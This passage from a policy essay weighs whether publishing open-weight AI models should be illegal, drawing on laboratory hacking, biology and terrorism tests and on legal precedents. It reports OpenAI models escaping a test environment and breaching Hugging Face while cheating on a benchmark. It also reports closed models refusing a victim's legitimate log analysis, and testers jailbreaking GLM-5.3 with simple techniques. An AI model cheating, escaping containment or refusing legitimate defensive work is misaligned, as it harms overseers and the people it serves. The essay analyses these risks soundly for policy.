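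This defence is especially valuable for open-weight models, because the developer cannot correct a fault after publication. But it also restricts independent research. One of the usual arguments for open release is that anyone can download and examine the model, yet an academic without authorisation cannot lawfully examine it for this.

### Europe

Most countries have focused on the images. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares national laws on sexual deepfakes of adults. South Korea imposes up to seven years in prison for creating them and up to three for possessing or even watching them. Australian federal law makes it a crime to transmit them, with a higher maximum penalty if the sender also made the image. Under such laws, an open-weight model is legal whatever its output, because the crime is what a person does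 with it.

The EU has been working on both approaches. In March 2026 its legislators were still negotiating rules to criminalize AI-generated child abuse material in every member state, according to the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). In October the IWF was still pressing the EU to act.

Negotiators also reportedly agreed in May to add a prohibition to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, that would apply from December 2, 2026. It would cover AI systems intended to produce child abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems put on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. The second part is much wider than the British test for child abuse generators because it tests a system's design, so a general-purpose product could fail it even if nobody meant harm.

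The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. But the Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is a model plus the other parts that make it usable, such as an interface. A company that builds an image app on open weights would have to meet the safeguards test. It is less clear whether someone who publishes only the weights has put a system on the market. If regulators decided that they had, they would then have to decide whether a measure that users can remove is reasonable.

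### The United States

American federal law is also mostly about images. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that Congress could not ban computer-generated child pornography outright if it was neither obscene nor made with real children. Prosecutors have since relied on statutes covering obscene images of minors and images altered to show an identifiable child. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish other intimate images, including realistic fakes, without the subject's consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A person who publishes a general image model has not published an intimate image, so none of these laws covers the weights.

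Even the law on images is unsettled when a person makes them in private. In *United States v. Anderegg*, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, which they said he had made with the open-weight model Stable Diffusion. In 2025 a trial judge dismissed the possession charge, ruling that the Constitution protects having obscene material in one's own home, but let the other charges proceed. The government appealed. Baker (2026), in *AI-generated CSAM after Anderegg*, advises police to expect more such cases and warns that the courts may take years to decide whether the crime has a victim.

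Some states also target suppliers and developers. California lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue people who knowingly facilitate them. A company also risks liability if it keeps supplying services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does. Texas comes closest to the British approach. Since January 2026 it has forbidden anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the sole intent of producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The sole-intent requirement excludes every general open-weight model from the ban, and it might also excuse someone who adapts a model for abuse but can point to any other use they had in mind.

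## How much do uncensored models add to the danger of cyberattack, biological attack and terrorism?

Most of the harm that people fear from language models has yet to happen, whereas police and charities can already count the abusive pictures that people have made with image models. The dispute over language models is therefore largely about what someone could do with one that they couldn't do already. A model that explains how to break into a network adds little danger if its user could have got the same help elsewhere.

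### Marginal risk as a subtraction

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm that would occur with the release minus the harm that would occur without it. Suppose criminals with today's tools would break into 100 hospitals next year, and into 110 if a developer published a new model. The marginal risk is ten break-ins, even if the criminals used the new model in 60 of the 110.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought this way of thinking into the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Under their framework, an analyst identifies a specific threat and assesses the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states any assumptions. When the researchers applied the framework to the studies available at the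 time, they found too little evidence to work out the marginal risk for most threats.

The added danger depends on the baseline used for comparison, which is hard to choose. Each open-weight model tends to be only somewhat better than the last, so each release can look harmless compared with the one before it, even if a year of releases adds up to a large change. A government deciding whether to block one model should compare it with what people can already download. If it is considering a ban on all future open-weight models, it has to compare a future with them to one without them.

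The baseline should also include closed models, because people jailbreak them, but an attacker who does so takes a risk. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers held back from using the best models partly because the companies running those models might later expose them. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026, removed that worry because an attacker can run it privately on eight high-end processors. On this view, an open-weight model adds danger even when it is no more capable than a closed one.

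### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

A July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two methods to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 suited a technically minded person who knew little about security, and the hardest eight required at least ten years of experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

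For the other measure, AISI had each model attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. A model may also stall because it cannot sustain a long plan, even if it is skilled at hacking.

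Together these results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models have about four to seven months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a similarly capable model without the safeguards. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

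Later in July, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that had alarmed officials in Washington. They used The Last Ones again, along with ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. At the last stage, arbitrary code execution, the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reports the American models' average score on ExploitBench.

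| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it access to the network.

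The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. A criminal who cannot get past them can use either a stronger model that may refuse or Kimi K3, whose safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work. Kimi K3 may therefore be the best hacking tool available to that criminal, although it is well behind the frontier.

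The Decoder suggests that closed models' safeguards may have limited Kimi K3's hacking ability. US officials accuse Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few good examples of hacking. This is a guess, but it fits Kimi K3's good results on general tests and bad results on this one. If it is right, a developer can overcome the limit by training its model directly on hacking, as Z.AI did next.

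### What changed with GLM-5.3

Z.AI trained its next model on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety testing.

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on September 29. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to trusted defenders. Vonk (2026) gives the results in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts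 and Mythos Preview in 56. In a harder test on 100 open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero on that test.

One of Anthropic's researchers also left GLM-5.3 working for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

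GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.AI, but testers with no such interest broadly agree. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the US agency NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar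 but not identical test.

The lag therefore remains, but GLM-5.3's rank matters less than the fact that it nearly matches the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 within five months of that decision. In April, the security expert Alex Stamos predicted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding flaws in about six months. The best closed models have since improved. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to Z.AI's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported in August.

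Scores like these may be somewhat inflated. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs for the model to find. GLM-5.3 had been trained on much of the original code, and its recall of that code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes this recall provided an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. The model would lack this advantage against a company's private software. Irregular saw closed models do the same thing, so the problem may inflate all the scores more than it distorts the gap between open and closed models.

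### Attacks outside the laboratory

Simulated networks are also easier targets than real ones. The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers built in a route to the goal. Success in it shows that a model can carry out an attack, but not how often its attacks would succeed against an organisation with competent security.

Real-world reports were reassuring for much of 2026. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported the view that the AI-made attack code seen so far was not very good and that attackers' skill lagged behind the models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Lambert thinks this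 weakens the case for banning open models.

The absence of known attacks using uncensored models only slightly weakens the case that these models add to the danger. A victim often cannot tell which model an intruder used, and when the intruder runs the model privately, no company has logs to check. Some intrusions also take months to discover. The absence of known attacks is good evidence against a sudden wave of disasters, but a moderate rise in ordinary crime would be hard to detect.

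A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October, at about the time Lambert was writing. The attacker reportedly used an open-source penetration-testing tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. Such tools look for ways into a network, and security staff use them to test their own defences. The committees call the episode an early warning, but their account relies on public reports, so the role of the DeepSeek model is less certain than the results of the laboratory tests.

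Even if the account is correct, the breaches alone don't establish the marginal risk. Estimating it would require knowing whether the attacker could have succeeded with a different model or conventional tools, and how well the banks had protected themselves. Where the model was running also matters, because a ban on publishing weights would not have removed a hosted DeepSeek service.

Uncensored models probably add a real and growing risk of hacking. In August 2026, unvetted people gained private access to an ability that had until recently been available only to selected organisations. Nobody knows how many additional successful attacks will follow.

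### Biological weapons

With biological weapons, researchers have to rely much more on indirect evidence, since they cannot ethically test whether a model helps someone make one.

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) is the standard example of how to test an open-weight model before release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They removed its refusals and trained it, with access to a web browser, on biological tasks relevant to creating a threat. The modified model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level. It scored slightly better on biology than other open-weight models but did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to release gpt-oss.

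That was a proper marginal-risk argument, and reasonable at the time, but it is now dated because it showed only that one model added little to what existed in August 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that during 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on their newest closed models because testing could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Open-weight models have since reached a similar general level. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. General ability is an imperfect guide to skill in biology, but the comparison makes it hard to keep assuming that the open-weight models are harmless.

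The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the "dual-use" biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or an attack. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

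This evidence does not measure the danger directly. It shows that a capable open-weight model will discuss biology that American models are more likely to block, but not how far that discussion would take a person who has never worked in a laboratory. A person who wants to spread a disease has to obtain materials, grow and handle a pathogen, and avoid detection and infection. A good written answer helps with only some of that work. Biology still deserves more caution than hacking, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

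### Terrorism

Most terrorist attacks need neither a pathogen nor a sophisticated hack, but AI companies' safety tests have rarely covered the more ordinary help that terrorists might want. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, ran a pilot in 2026 to fill part of this gap. It listed 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism, tested 26 of them on 27 models (23 of them open-weight) and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each prompt was a single question with no jailbreak or follow-up, and came in versions that gave a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no purpose.

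The models refused outright 57% of the time. About a third of the responses gave real help, judged against what an automated web search could collect in a comparable time. In 15% of cases, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. Claiming to be a researcher, instead of admitting to a harmful purpose, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

The pilot's clearest evidence about uncensored models comes from two whose safety training had been deliberately removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The marginal risk is the difference between these models and ordinary ones, which varies by subject. Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, so removing the refusals makes many more answers available. But they already complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. An uncensored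 model adds much less risk there, because a terrorist could often get the answer from an ordinary model.

The pilot also gives little support to the idea that closed models are safe and open ones are not. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude ranked as the two safest. However, Falcon3's refusals do not protect against people who remove them.

The pilot tested only two stripped models, too few to show how stripped models behave in general. Removing refusals can also damage a model, so an uncensored model's answer may be confidently wrong. A user who persists after a refusal would get more out of the ordinary models than the single questions in the pilot did. The grades cover only the text of the answers, and nobody tested whether a person with those answers could do something that they could not have done before.

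Sceptics think the argument fails at this last step. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and even businesses with strong incentives to use AI have been slow to reorganise their work around it. These sceptics think AI saves terrorists time on things they already do but does not make new kinds of attack possible. They regard the more alarming forecasts as worst cases that nobody has seen happen.

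Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a stripped model on a private computer is cheap and easy to use, and that no company can monitor it or cut off access. This argument is persuasive for small models but less so for the largest. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and will not run on ordinary home equipment, although somebody could strip such a model and offer it as a hosted service from a country that tolerates it.

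The sceptics may also be too quick to dismiss gains in efficiency. A person planning an attack alone might gain a lot from patient help that would be of little use to an organised group, whose members can research targets and correct each other's mistakes. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people got operational help from AI, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that terrorists use AI, but not that the deaths would have been avoided without it, or that uncensored open-weight models were responsible.

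### Does open access help defenders or attackers more?

Marginal risk is a net figure, so it has to include attacks that open-weight models prevent. Supporters of open release think the models prevent more attacks than they enable, at least in computer security.

Their best example is the breach of the hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the logs of the attack. Hugging Face then turned to open models that it could run itself, reportedly including GLM-5.2.

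The refusals exposed a weakness in closed models' safeguards. Records of an attack contain much the same material as instructions for one, so a filter strict enough to block an attacker's requests may also block the victim's. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, argues that defenders who cannot run advanced AI on their own machines are constrained when speed matters most. Closed models carried out this attack, so keeping weights private does not prevent every attack.

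Even under a ban on open weights, some defenders could get good tools through vetted access to closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They could start repairing these before attackers had a comparable model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, while Z.AI gave vetted security partners only a two-week head start before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Vetted access gives defenders a longer lead when the weights stay closed, but a small company under attack may not have been approved and may not have time to apply.

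Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web reports that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can replace its computer systems.

Open access to AI models probably helps well-staffed defenders and harms badly maintained systems, at least until those systems are updated. A large software company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its code before selling it, which benefits every customer. A hospital with old equipment gains little from knowing about flaws it cannot fix, while an attacker needs only one of them. No one has measured which effect is larger.

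Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects attackers to have the advantage in biology. In its July statement on open-weight models, Anthropic rejects the claim in the technology companies' open letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, as with the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

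Amodei's company sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones, so neither is a neutral judge. His argument also assumes that a model can get an attacker through the laboratory work, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence. But even if that assumption is wrong, defenders can respond faster to a cyberattack than to a biological one. A software company can write a patch and send it to millions of machines within days, while a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture before the public can get it. Even a defender with an equally good model would therefore start far behind a biological attacker.

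## Does it follow that open-weight models should be illegal?

The simplest argument for a ban on publishing weights runs as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably censor a model once its weights are public.
2. Uncensored models enable serious harm.
3. Therefore, publishing a model's weights should be illegal.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises only describe models and the conclusion is about what the law should do. Someone could accept both premises and still oppose a ban, perhaps because they expect it to fail or think open-weight models do more good than harm. The argument also generalizes from some models to all of them. GLM-5.3 can build attacks on a web browser, but a ban on all open weights would also cover a small model that only translates menus.

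To repair the argument, supporters of a ban need a further premise about when the law should forbid something. There are at least three candidates:

- Control: the law should ban anything that its maker cannot control after release.
- Net harm: the law should ban anything that does more harm than good, unless a better remedy exists.
- Precaution: if a risk is irreversible, the law should ban its source before anyone has proved that harm will follow.

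### Should the law ban whatever its maker cannot control?

If the control premise were true, encryption software, computers and chemistry textbooks should all be illegal. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. After publishing it, the author cannot stop drug traffickers from using it or, if it is well designed, read their messages. The same software protects bank transfers and medical records, and most democracies allow it. Computer manufacturers do not supervise the programs their customers run, and the publisher of a chemistry textbook cannot recall the copies it has sold or choose who learns from them.

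A supporter of a ban might reply that a model is more dangerous than a textbook. A textbook doesn't answer follow-up questions or correct a reader's mistakes, and it cannot break into a company's network. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it concerns harm rather than control, since the publisher has equally little control over both.

The law does ban some things outright. Mark MacCarthy, whose Tech Policy Press commentary favours outlawing models that fail a safety assessment, cites guns, which some governments ban, and child sexual abuse images. American law also forbids people to possess the smallpox virus without government authority and, with a few exceptions, to make or sell devices mainly useful for secret eavesdropping. Lack of control does not explain these bans. A pistol is no harder to control in Britain than in the United States, yet Britain bans almost all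 private handguns and the United States does not, because their legislators weighed the harm against the lawful uses and reached different conclusions. The law also bans some things that their providers control completely. In Britain it is illegal to run a website that undresses people in photographs, even if the operator logs every request.

MacCarthy uses his examples to argue only that a ban can be worth having even though some people will break it, and he is right. But this answers just one objection to a ban and does not establish what a government should ban.

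Lack of control still matters because it removes a remedy. Nobody can restrict a released model the way X restricted Grok. A comparison of the possible remedies should include this loss, but the loss alone cannot settle which remedy is best.

### How copyright law separates a tool from its misuse

American courts have already dealt with products that their makers cannot control after sale. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Universal and Disney sued Sony rather than the viewers who used its Betamax video recorder to copy films and programmes from television. Surveys showed that most owners recorded a programme to watch it once later, which the Court considered lawful. Sony's only contact with these customers was at the sale. The Court held that Sony was not liable for any unlawful copying, because the machine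 was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

The studios also complained that whenever someone used a Betamax, the copyright owner "has lost control over his program". This complaint is very close to the control premise. It did not persuade the Court, because the studios had not shown that the loss of control was likely to harm them.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that a distributor is liable for unlawful use of its product if it promotes that use, for example by advertising it. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files from each other's computers. Neither company ran a central server, so neither could see what its users copied. A statistician working for the copyright owners found that nearly 90% of the files on one of the networks were copyrighted. The Court did not base liability on that figure, or on the companies' knowledge that people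 were misusing the software. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that was being sued. Neither had tried to develop filters, and both earned more from advertising as people copied more, which the Court treated as supporting evidence of their intent.

The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of liability again in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A jury had awarded music companies $1 billion because the internet provider Cox kept serving customers it knew were repeat infringers. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Under the majority's rule, a company is liable only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. The Congressional Research Service expects this rule to also protect AI companies when their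 users infringe copyright.

If lawmakers applied the same distinction to open-weight models, the publisher of a general model such as gpt-oss would be treated as Sony was. The model has many lawful uses, and knowing that some people will misuse it would not be enough to make the publisher liable. Someone who strips a model's refusals and advertises the result to ransomware gangs would be treated as Grokster was. A person who posts a stripped model without comment would probably not be liable, since security testers have lawful uses for it. Britain's offences on image generators draw a similar line, based on the purpose for which someone made, adapted or supplied the generator.

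The distinction is a limited guide to whether a ban is wise. In *Sony*, the Court was deciding what Congress had already prohibited, and it acknowledged that Congress might take a fresh look at the technology. In *Grokster*, it accepted that when very many people misuse a product, action against the distributor may be the only practical remedy. Copyright infringement causes financial losses, which a court can compensate afterwards. The same rule would work badly for smallpox, because vaccine research is a substantial lawful use of the virus and one misuse could kill millions. The rule suits tools whose worst single misuse is tolerable, which describes most current open-weight models but may not describe all future ones.

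### Comparing a ban with the alternatives

The net-harm premise fits these cases better because it would allow encryption and forbid private stocks of smallpox. It also requires supporters of a ban to show that no better remedy exists.

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, suggests basing remedies on the principle that people should answer for the decisions they control. He compares AI to driving, where carmakers have to meet safety standards, drivers need licences and must stay under an alcohol limit, and bars can lose their licences. With an open-weight model, the developer would be responsible for testing and the decision to release. A company that builds a product on the model would be responsible for what data and tools it can reach, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

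Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, borrows the idea of the least-cost avoider from the economics of law, meaning the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. He thinks this may often be the firm that provides access to a model, because it can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests. That is plausible for models on rented computers, but not for those that people run at home. Imposing duties on these firms would therefore prevent only some of the harm, and whether a ban would do better depends on how much harm each would prevent.

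Whether a ban on publishing weights is better than a lesser measure can depend on how much harm open-weight models add, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Let H be that harm per year, in any unit. Suppose a ban would prevent only 30% of it, because people would still have old copies and foreign sources, and would sacrifice 4 units of benefit. Suppose a lesser measure, such as duties on inference providers, would prevent 20%, with a loss of 0.5 units. The net benefit of the ban is 0.3H − 4, and that of the lesser measure is 0.2H − 0.5. The ban is better only if 0.1H exceeds 3.5, so H must exceed 35.

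| Harm (H), invented | Net benefit of the lesser measure | Net benefit of the ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.1 | −3.4 | Neither |
| 20 | 3.5 | 2.0 | Lesser measure |
| 50 | 9.5 | 11.0 | Ban |

When H is 20, the ban does more good than harm but is still the wrong choice. It is therefore not enough for supporters to show that a ban is better than doing nothing.

The answer depends heavily on how much harm the ban prevents. If it prevented 25% instead of 30%, H would have to exceed 70. If it prevented only 20%, it would not be better than the lesser measure, however large the harm. A government might also adopt both measures. If the ban prevented 30% of the harm remaining after the lesser measure, it would be worth adding once H exceeded about 17. This threshold would be higher if the two measures mostly stopped the same people.

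Whether anyone can censor the model affects the calculation only by changing the other numbers in it. H would be smaller if refusals were permanent, and lesser measures would work better if developers could repair released copies. Compared with a lesser measure that prevented 28% of the harm at the same cost, the ban would be preferable only if H exceeded 175.

In practice, nobody knows the real numbers, especially for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster would cause 5,000 units of harm, in the same invented units. If it has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected annual harm is 50, and the ban is the better choice. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected harm is 25, and the lesser measure is better. The evidence on biological weapons is not precise enough to distinguish between probabilities that close together.

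### Is it right to ban before there is proof?

The precaution premise is a response to this uncertainty. If the government allows the release of a dangerous model, it cannot recall the copies. It can later allow a harmless model that it had blocked, although people will have gone without the model in the meantime. Buytaert strongly supports open weights, but he considers irreversibility the best argument for restricting them.

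Acting before harm occurs is also quite normal in law. Even in *Sony*, the Court asked the studios to show only "some meaningful likelihood" of future harm, rather than prove that they had already suffered it. In their open letter, published by Microsoft (2026), the technology companies say that openness allows for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That would be a poor rule for governments to apply to irreversible releases, because the weights could no longer be recalled by the time someone had demonstrated the harm.

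But the precaution premise as stated would ban far too much, because every release of weights is irreversible, even the release of a model that only translates menus. The premise has to be limited to risks that are both severe and reasonably likely, and it then needs some of the same evidence as the net-harm premise. It also supports blocking the first release at each new level of ability much more strongly than blocking later ones. After Z.AI published GLM-5.3, anyone could download a model with its hacking skills, so blocking an equally capable model a month later would have prevented little.

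Buytaert argues that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with existing tools. The government should also have clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, and not just move access to another country. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met that standard, though he expected that one eventually would. GLM-5.3, which appeared the next month, is a large advance in hacking ability, but nobody has shown that it makes harm on that scale much easier.

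A government can ask for evidence of danger without waiting for victims, because testers can measure a model's abilities before its developer publishes the weights. In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei argues that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". This is the most reasonable version of the precaution premise because it requires proof of dangerous ability, which can be available before release, instead of proof of harm. It is weakest in biology, where tests measure knowledge and planning much better than they measure success in a laboratory.

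### The case for waiting

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues against pushing for a ban now. He doubts that open release can last, and he expects governments to end it after a first, limited disaster. He would rather wait for them to do so.

His reasoning is mainly political. He thinks voters and officials resist paying to prepare for a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun, and he cites the September 11 attacks and Covid-19. People who call for early action therefore use up a lot of goodwill and usually lose, so he thinks they should do it only when the first warning would come too late.

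Alexander thinks governments will have plenty of warning about hacking. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would step in long before the internet became unusable. He argues similarly about bioterrorism. Attackers outside governments have mostly been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the incidents Wikipedia lists is zero. AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Someone might then kill two people with anthrax letters instead of one, and Alexander expects the government would panic and ban everything.

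Alexander makes an exception for an AI that tries to seize power itself, because a sufficiently intelligent one would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. This gives little support to a ban on open weights in particular, since he expects the best closed models to stay about six months ahead, and the danger would probably appear there first. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, likewise argues that governments should stop development at the frontier, and that doing so does not require banning open weights. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models, but is right about where the most capable systems are.

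Waiting also has a benefit, because open weights let people own the AI they depend on instead of using it on a company's terms. Defenders might still find ways to keep the harm small. Alexander would be shocked if they did, but he thinks they deserve the chance to try.

His argument is mostly advice to campaigners about where to direct their effort. A government that already has the votes for a ban has less reason to worry about wasting goodwill. Its case for waiting depends on whether a warning would come in time.

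### Will there be a warning, and would it help?

Alexander himself raises the main objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that models could go from doubling an attack's deadliness to multiplying it a thousandfold without anyone attempting an attack in between. If, to use invented numbers again, attempts happen at random once every two years on average and models make this jump in one year, there is a 61% chance of no attempt in that year. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If it raised them to two a year, the chance of no attempt would fall to 14%. He also expects hacking alone to get the public's attention.

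These replies help, but an attempt would serve as a warning about open-weight models only if investigators could link it to one, which may be as hard as it is for hacking. The first serious incident might also involve a different kind of AI. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, thinks it is very likely to happen inside a leading closed lab. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fits that prediction, and a public alarmed by such an event might not think of open weights.

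Governments may also react less readily than Alexander expects. Tech Against Terrorism has linked dozens of deaths to AI-assisted plots and attacks, yet Washington has not banned open-weight models. The comparison is imperfect, because the attackers used many different tools and an anthrax attack would frighten people more, but it still counts against the idea that two deaths would be enough.

Even a prompt reaction might come too late. After a gunman murdered sixteen children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996, Britain banned almost all private handguns, and owners handed theirs in. If a terrorist used an open-weight model to plan a massacre, the government could block the next model, but other people would still have copies of the one the terrorist used. They might also have copies of better models published during the investigation.

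In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that a late reaction would probably be harsher. He agrees that smaller disasters may come first if the danger arises gradually enough, but he doubts governments will respond seriously until many people have been hurt. By then, dangerous models would already be on private computers, and the government could regain control only by watching what people do with them. He expects extensive surveillance at best and authoritarian rule at worst, and thinks everyone would have stayed freer if the developer had never released the model. Özcan and colleagues, who want open release to continue, similarly warn that a single major misuse could turn the public against it. If they are right, supporters of open weights have their own reason to accept some limits early.

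The case for acting earlier is much stronger for biology than for hacking. Vaccines take longer to develop than software patches. Hacking incidents are also frequent, and each one gives the government better evidence about H, whereas the first warning of a biological threat could be a catastrophic attack. This supports testing the most capable models before release and blocking any that would give real help with a pandemic weapon, but not banning all open-weight models, which even MacCarthy calls a "terrible idea".

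## Do AI safety laws already make open release unlawful in practice?

As of December 2026, no AI safety law in force in the United States, the European Union or China prohibits publishing weights as such. But legislators can end open release without mentioning it, by imposing duties that only the operator of a closed model can perform. Critics accused California's legislature of this in 2024, and a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 raises the same problem. Of the laws in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to preventing open release, because it could block a particular model whose developer cannot make it safe enough beforehand.

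### How a law can ban open weights without naming them

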